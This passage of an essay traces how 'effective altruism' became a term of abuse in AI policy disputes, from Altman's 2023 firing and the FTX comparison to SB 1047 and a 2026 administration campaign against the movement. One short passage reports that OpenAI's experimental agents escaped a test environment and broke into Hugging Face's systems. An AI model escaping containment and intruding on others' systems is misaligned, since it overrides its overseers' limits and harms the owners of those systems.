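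Sutskever also described a proposal that weekend for a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had made the first approach. He was "very unhappy" about the proposal, but remembered the other directors as much more favourable, Toner most of all. The talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Toner told the court that the merger had been "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", according to Field and Lopatto in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. Considering a merger with a company founded by OpenAI's safety-minded defectors suggests sympathy with them. However, the directors had by then lost most of their staff's support and needed someone who could run an AI laboratory, and there is no sign that they had planned the merger beforehand.

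### Who promoted the EA explanation

While the board kept silent, Altman's advisers, including the crisis communications specialist Chris Lehane, built a public case for his return. Farrow and Marantz report that Lehane has insisted that rogue "effective altruists" orchestrated a coup, and that Reid Hoffman, the early investor, told Microsoft's Satya Nadella that the firing might be due to "effective-altruism craziness". Hoffman was guessing, while Lehane was working to get Altman reinstated. The explanation could still be true, but it did not come only from bystanders trying to interpret a vague press release.

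OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy raised the subject again at Sutskever's deposition two years later. She asked him whether Toner had worked with Open Philanthropy, whether Holden Karnofsky was associated with it too, and whether Karnofsky was married to Daniela Amodei of Anthropic. Her questions suggested a link between Toner and a competitor through a former employer and a marriage. Sutskever said he had only "vague knowledge" of Toner's time at Open Philanthropy, which makes it seem less likely that he had joined an effective altruist plot against Altman.

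Even so, EA may have helped make the firing possible by supplying some of the people who were prepared to carry it out. Toner and McCauley took AI risk seriously and were unusually willing to put the mission before the company. Without two such directors, Sutskever might never have found a majority. But the directors' reasons for firing Altman mostly concerned Altman himself.

### The clumsy execution and the defeat

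EA is a somewhat better explanation of how the directors carried out the firing, but still not a very good one. They did not hear Altman's or Brockman's side before voting, look at the two men's personnel files, or consult Microsoft or any other investor. WilmerHale criticised the lack of a full inquiry. Robertson, Lopatto and Field report in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* that Murati said the process was not one people could trust. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience "in board matters", which partly supports Semafor's complaint about practical skill. But Sutskever was himself one of the four directors, and had known Altman for eight years.

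The directors also acted quickly and secretly because they were afraid of Altman. Toner said on the podcast that if he had got any inkling of their plans, he would have done everything in his power to undermine the board. Sutskever did not show Altman the memo because he thought that if Altman learned of the directors' discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". Their fear was reasonable, given how the next five days went. But because of the secrecy, they had no case ready when employees asked what Altman had done.

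The directors' defeat had little to do with philosophy. They had the legal power to fire Altman, but he had the loyalty of the staff and the backing of Microsoft, which offered to hire them all. Sutskever had expected employees not to feel strongly either way. Toner had counted on Murati, the interim chief executive, to defend a decision her own complaints had helped bring about, but Murati was the first to sign the letter demanding that the board resign. "She was waiting to see which way the wind would blow," Toner testified, "and she didn't realize that she was the wind." Sutskever then signed as well, because he thought OpenAI would otherwise be destroyed. Better directors might have lined up their allies first, but it is not obvious that effective altruism was the reason these directors didn't.

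### The comparison with FTX

The second charge was that FTX and OpenAI followed the same pattern. Bankman-Fried ran FTX and controlled a trading firm, Alameda Research, which secretly used FTX customers' deposits. When customers rushed to withdraw their money in November 2022, about $8 billion was missing, and the exchange went bankrupt. On 2 November 2023, a jury in New York convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy. OpenAI's directors fired Altman 15 days later, so the comparison came readily to mind.

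Roberts opened his *Fortune* column by observing that a famous start-up run by a man named Sam had blown up two Novembers in a row. He called this a coincidence and said the two men were "wildly different", but thought their companies shared a link to effective altruism. At FTX, he wrote, the talk of doing good "turned out to be flimflam to justify robbing people", whereas OpenAI was "more complicated". He quoted Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, who said that if this was an "EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had "torched $80B of value". The *Wall Street Journal* made the connection mainly through timing, presenting OpenAI's crisis as another blow to a movement whose best-known backer had just been convicted of fraud. Both publications had good grounds for saying that EA's reputation had suffered, but this doesn't show that the two crises had a common cause.

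The critics Bloomberg cited proposed the idea that "the ends justify the means" as a common cause. On this view, people who judge acts by their total consequences can talk themselves into almost anything if the imagined benefit is large enough. Bankman-Fried could tell himself that other people's money would do more good in his hands, and OpenAI's directors could reason that the safety of humanity was worth the loss of an $86 billion company. Toner's remark about destroying OpenAI seems to fit this explanation.

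This theory is hard to reconcile with Roberts's version. If Bankman-Fried's ideals were insincere, they did not drive him to steal, and his case cannot show that sincere effective altruists are dangerous. If he was sincere, his case is more worrying for the movement because it shows that such reasoning can lead to fraud, but Altman's firing involved no fraud. The directors removed him by a written decision that the bylaws allowed, and announced it the day after they signed it. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo owned no shares in the company, and Sutskever put billions of dollars of his own at risk. Bankman-Fried took customers' deposits and hid this from them. OpenAI's investors had a frightening weekend, but they still owned part of the company, which was valued at $852 billion by May 2026.

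The two affairs had some similarities. Both involved people from one small movement, in which a few very rich donors paid for much of the work and many of the leading figures knew each other. In both, members of the movement had gained positions of trust partly because other members vouched for them. Semafor likened the way the two groups handled risk, writing that Bankman-Fried, too, had surrounded himself with fellow effective altruists and ignored established norms.

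Garrison Lovely, who rejected Semafor's account of the board, drew his own parallels between FTX and OpenAI in Obsolete. He thought effective altruists put too much faith in heroic individuals and too little in institutions. FTX had almost no safeguards against its founder and a culture of hero worship around him. OpenAI had a nonprofit board as a safeguard, but it was too weak to withstand a charismatic founder backed by a company worth nearly $3 trillion. Lovely also wrote that Altman had earlier lost his job leading Y Combinator over concerns that he put his own interests first, though Paul Graham, the incubator's founder, disputes accounts that Altman was fired.

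Lovely's most telling parallel reverses the critics' comparison by likening OpenAI's board to the early Alameda employees who tried to force out Bankman-Fried. In April 2018, as Semafor itself first reported, employees with links to EA tried to remove him because of his dishonesty and reckless risk-taking. They lacked the power to do so and resigned together. They also warned the Centre for Effective Altruism, but he stayed on the board of its American branch until 2019. The movement's trust in an insider did serious harm in this case, but the people who saw through him were also effective altruists. At OpenAI, the directors who had lost confidence in Altman's honesty had the power to remove him and used it, but within a week he was reinstated and three of them had left the board.

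## How "EA" became a term of abuse in AI policy disputes

"EA" is a term of abuse when someone uses it to discredit a person or a bill, whether or not the target has any link to the movement. In a documented complaint about money or influence, by contrast, the critic names a grant, a job or a donor, and readers can check that it exists and argue about what effect it had. The two often appear in the same article, where a real grant to one group makes the insult easier to apply to many others.

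### Washington before the firing

Complaints about EA's influence on AI policy began before Altman was fired. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reports that the three senators leading work on AI for the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, each had one of these fellows. A fourth senator's fellow had come straight from OpenAI. A 1970 law lets nonprofits pay for government staff in this way, but many of Politico's sources saw a conflict of interest.

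Critics feared that the fellows would turn Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrain AI companies immediately. The Trump administration alleged nearly the opposite three years later. In *Politico article on Open Phil, Horizon Fellowship and EA*, a discussion on the EA Forum, one member thought Politico's article implied that the movement was "extending shadowy tendrils into government policy". The article's tone may have been sinister, but it identified the funder and the offices, so others could check the complaint. *Catalogue of POLITICO reports and other cited articles*, a post on the rationalist site LessWrong, records that the reporter, Brendan Bordelon, made the complaint the subject of a series.

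Conservatives later took up the same complaint. In November 2025 the Washington Examiner published an article about it, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The newspaper quoted Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, who thought it improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funder has an interest, an objection that doesn't depend on any opinion about effective altruism.

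### California's SB 1047

The label became common in 2024, during the fight over a California bill called SB 1047. The bill would have required companies that spent more than $100 million training a model to test it for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build weapons of mass destruction. When somebody posted a list of EA-affiliated organisations that supported the bill, Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, which was campaigning against it, replied, "EA just doing EA things". Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, called this "a dismissive swipe". Tan was right that such organisations backed the bill, but he didn't address whether it was a good one.

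The policy writer Dean Ball made a fuller case in his Pirate Wires article *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*. He called the bill's co-sponsor, the Center for AI Safety, "Effective Altruism-based" and noted that it had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy. He also reported that the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded a start-up that might have sold services to companies complying with the law. Hendrycks announced that he would divest. Both complaints are documented, and the second would be serious whatever Hendrycks believed.

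Ball was less careful about the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener. Open Philanthropy had given $500,000 to a group that sponsored one of Wiener's housing bills, and Ball treated this as part of a long-standing influence that helped explain Wiener's views on AI. But a shared interest in building more homes is weak evidence of where his views on AI came from. Ball also wrote that almost all relevant parties outside the EA community opposed the bill. The opposition was broad and included Nancy Pelosi and the AI researchers Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li, but Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent scientists, supported the bill.

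Elon Musk's company xAI, which Hendrycks advised, also supported the bill, according to *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog. Anthropic, supposedly the movement's own company, withheld its support until Wiener had amended the bill. Nathan Calvin, who worked for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm, told KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, that people could support the bill without finding "AI-terminator" scenarios plausible, since AI might also help hackers attack infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

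### Sacks, a super PAC and the Pentagon

David Sacks, who had wanted investors on OpenAI's board in 2023, became the Trump administration's AI and cryptocurrency adviser in 2025. That October he accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that would favour it over smaller rivals. In November he called his opponents the "Doomer Industrial Complex" and claimed that its money had turned Americans against AI. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traced the claim to the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI. She estimated that a few donors, mainly Dustin Moskovitz through Open Philanthropy, had put more than $1 billion into such work.

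The funding is real, but Sacks's argument depended on it having shaped public opinion. His evidence was a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% of Americans. The two countries differ in many other ways, including how freely people can criticise a government priority. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, told Roytburg that most people's fears concern cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not what the billionaires talk about. If he is right, the funding did little to shape those fears. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported technological progress and that leaders of both parties shared its view of the risks.

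By contrast, Alex Bores had real links to EA, but the advertising against him seems to have ignored them. Bores, a New York state legislator, wrote the RAISE Act, an AI safety law, and then ran for Congress. Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million behind it, pledged to spend at least $10 million against him. Its backers included Marc Andreessen's investment firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Bores (2026) wrote in *The Nation* that the fund's founders said they wanted to "make an example" of him.

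Bores had admirers among effective altruists. On the EA Forum, a commenter on *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act* praised his "great EA-minded staff", and the LessWrong post *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* repeated its author's view that giving to him was among the most cost-effective opportunities they had ever encountered. Opponents could have used these ties against him if they thought voters cared about effective altruism. But according to another EA Forum appeal, *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, the attack ads focused on his former job at the data company Palantir and avoided AI safety because the fund's position on it was so unpopular. The writer supported Bores, so this account of the ads is not neutral.

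Bores lost the Democratic primary in June 2026 to Micah Lasher, a co-sponsor of the RAISE Act. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) warned against crediting the money with his defeat, since Bores had been polling in single digits before the fund made him famous.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used the EA label against Anthropic in a contract dispute early in 2026. The company had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth accused it of using the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism to "strong arm the United States military into submission", as Nolan and Forlini later reported in *Fortune*. Whether or not a supplier should set such limits, neither depends on EA's ideas. Civil libertarians, for example, object to mass surveillance for reasons that don't rest on concern for future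 generations.

In a piece online by June, a columnist for the conservative site Townhall went further and called the movement's adherents "a direct and undeniable threat" to American AI. So people on the right were already using the insult before the administration built a campaign around it.

### September 2026

The campaign followed several alarming months. In July OpenAI disclosed that its experimental agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A week later about 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI development. On 8 September researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic with a public warning that people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, a long essay critical of the rationalists,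 Duncan (2026) thought many people first heard of the issue through Coxon's letter. Dario Amodei, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all called for slower development.

On 14 September, President Trump told Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that "the whole thing is a hoax". At about the same time, the Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Its under secretary for research, Emil Michael, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Sacks, who had by then left his White House post but still advised Trump, revived the phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex". Scribner (2026) collected these remarks for Axios in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. Two days later, Gold (2026) wrote in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* that officials were casting effective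 altruists as the enemy.

These attacks concerned where the warnings came from. The administration's policy argument, that a slowdown would let China overtake the United States, deserves an answer, but the word "Americanism" is not an argument about policy. The "EA" label also doesn't fit most of the people who had just asked for a slowdown, including Altman, whom effective altruists had supposedly tried to destroy in 2023.

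In *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, published in The Free Press on 14 September, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar (2026), called EA "the unseen force driving AI safety discourse" and its followers "the Leninist vanguard of the algorithmic age". By this he meant a small group who believe that they understand the future and that this entitles them to force everyone else to comply. He also argued that a morality that counts all beings equally gives no priority to one's own country, species or children.

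Sankar had identified a real disagreement. Many effective altruists do think that a stranger abroad matters as much as a neighbour, and some do work on the welfare of shrimp. But he inferred from the movement's funding of AI safety that it controlled the whole debate, and the 1,300 signatures are hard to attribute to a small vanguard. His company also sells software to the armed forces, and one of its co-founders, Joe Lonsdale, helped to fund Leading the Future.

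The following week a memo began circulating in the White House. *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that it was written by a Trump political adviser who does not work there. Later accounts left out this detail, and a report by the news agency AFP called it "a White House memo". The adviser wrote that effective altruism had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". The memo also brought up abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, without tying any of them directly to Amodei. It named him and his sister Daniela among the people who built the EA network, and called their connections "The Anthropic knot".

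Officials had other reasons to dislike Anthropic. Curi and Caputo reported that the White House and its allies thought the company had too many Biden-era liberals, and one senior official said Amodei was "a little too weird" for Trump. "EA" was a convenient label for these complaints. In a 2024 survey cited by Nolan and Forlini, 70% of effective altruists leaned left, and their average age was 32.

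Friendly media joined the attacks. The *New York Post* called EA a "wacky cult". The conservative site HotAir published *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI* (Strom, 2026), a headline that linked the critics' two favourite targets. The financial claim has some basis, because Bankman-Fried's companies invested about $500 million in Anthropic before collapsing.

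The *Stanford Review*, a student newspaper, tried to document a conspiracy. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) examined two leaders of Guidelight AI Standards, a nonprofit that helped to organise the July letter. One, Page Hedley, had held an EA Forum account since 2015, spoken at an EA conference and worked for an EA funder, so his tie to the movement is solid. The evidence on the other, Steven Adler, was that he had worked at an institute whose founder Wang called an effective altruist, and had donated to a political fund that Anthropic also supported indirectly. Almost anyone who has worked in AI policy could be linked to EA on evidence like that. Even proof that both men had EA ties would not explain why 1,300 other people signed the letter.

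Some of the wider hostility to "doomers" may have been paid for. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* concluded that more than 80 influencers had probably taken money to share pro-industry articles, some of which attacked "AI doomers". The Midas Project, a group critical of the AI industry, published the investigation in November. One post disclosed that it was an advertisement and mentioned a group connected to Brockman and Andreessen. The payments are mostly inferred, and the investigation does not connect them to the Pentagon's post.

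### Anthropic's distance from the movement

Anthropic has tried to distance itself from the label. Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology," and Amanda Askell, a philosopher who joined the company early, said that EA was "not a theme of the organization." Dario Amodei has also insisted that he is not a member.

The two women spoke the year before the administration's campaign, so they were not reacting to it. But a company can have ties to a movement whose label its leaders reject. The Amodeis have old links to Open Philanthropy, and Daniela's husband, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic. Scribner cited *Time*'s finding that the company's early staff and funders had deep EA ties. The memo's "knot" therefore fairly describes some relationships, but Dario Amodei did not found the movement, and the ties do not show that he takes instructions from it.

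### Replies from effective altruists

Peter Singer, the philosopher whose work inspired the movement's founders, answered the Pentagon on 20 October in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (Singer, 2026). He contrasted the administration's cuts to foreign aid with the work of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that has directed $1.4 billion to charities that it expects to save more than 340,000 lives. This is a strong answer to the claim that effective altruists care only about robots and shrimp, but it doesn't address their influence on AI policy. On AI, Singer argued that effective altruists had warned for a decade that it might not obey its makers, and that the recent break-ins had proved them right. He added that he was not a doomer himself.

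Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, was more conciliatory. In the AFP report of 9 November 2026, which eNCA published as *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, he conceded that EA's ideas are "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes". But he thought it "false to say EA is AI safety", and said that global health had received much more money than AI for many years.

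Others think AI safety is becoming less tied to EA. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, wrote that many people now join AI safety because of AI and have no particular interest in EA. She also called those who think extinction more likely than not a loud minority. If she is right, "EA" is becoming a less accurate description of AI safety just as officials have begun to use the two terms interchangeably.

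### Too close to the AI companies

Robinson's point about money is open to challenge. In Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026), Jacob Davis calculated that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, made about $840 million of grants in 2025. Nearly $490 million went to long-term and existential risks, overwhelmingly AI safety, and about $150 million to global health and development. Both could be right, since Robinson was talking about the whole movement over many years and Davis about one funder in one year. Still, Coefficient Giving is the largest funder, and the figures show that it has moved toward long-term and existential risks.

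Davis argued that this money mostly circulates within a small, privileged subculture around the technology industry. He also argued that much research meant to make AI safe has made it more capable, and that companies like Anthropic have profited. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) likewise argued that the movement had grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. The essay appeared in the online magazine *AI Frontiers*, which has also published Dan Hendrycks's attack on utilitarians at AI companies. Hendrycks was behind the supposedly EA bill in California.

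Émile Torres, already a critic of effective altruism in 2023, called Anthropic "basically an EA organization" in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (2026) and warned that the company's share sale would send billions of dollars to the movement. Torres considers effective altruists dangerous because they are building advanced AI, and Sacks because they would stop America from building it. Both can find examples, since some effective altruists work at AI companies and others lobby for regulation.

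### What the public thinks

The campaign does not seem to have reassured many people about AI. Nolan and Forlini cite a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, but they do not give the sample size or question wording. They also suggest that anti-AI feeling grew after the attacks began, which a single figure cannot show.

Evidence about EA itself is more limited. According to Singer, polling by *The Economist* found majority support for the movement among people familiar with its tenets. He does not say how many people were asked, what they were asked, or how many were familiar with EA. That last number matters because people who already know about an obscure movement may be unusually friendly to it. Singer compares the result with Trump's net approval of minus 26, but that figure covers the whole public, so the comparison favors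 EA.

### FTX remembered, the firing forgotten

People who use the label mostly bring up Bankman-Fried rather than the attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, which suggests that the label doesn't owe its force to that event. Scribner's explainer mentions Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction, but the only part of OpenAI's past it mentions is the $30 million grant of 2017. The AFP report says that FTX badly damaged the movement. Neither mentions Altman's firing, nor does Roytburg's account of Sacks's attack in 2025. The memo's author made sure to include Bankman-Fried too. On the left, *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) begins with the collapse of FTX and then turns to the Pentagon's post.

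By the summer of 2024, some attacks no longer mentioned the firing. Ball left it out of his article on SB 1047, even though Pirate Wires had earlier blamed it on "decel cult members". The post on Scott Alexander's blog mentions the firing only because the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who supported the bill, is married to Tasha McCauley.

A fraud conviction is more useful for attacking EA than a boardroom dispute whose causes are still contested. By September 2026 the firing had also become awkward to bring up, because Altman himself was asking for a slowdown. Some of the people from the 2023 dispute were still involved, however. Sacks, Andreessen and Tan had all taken the accelerationist or investors' side in that year's arguments, and Brockman had lost his seat on OpenAI's board when Altman was fired.
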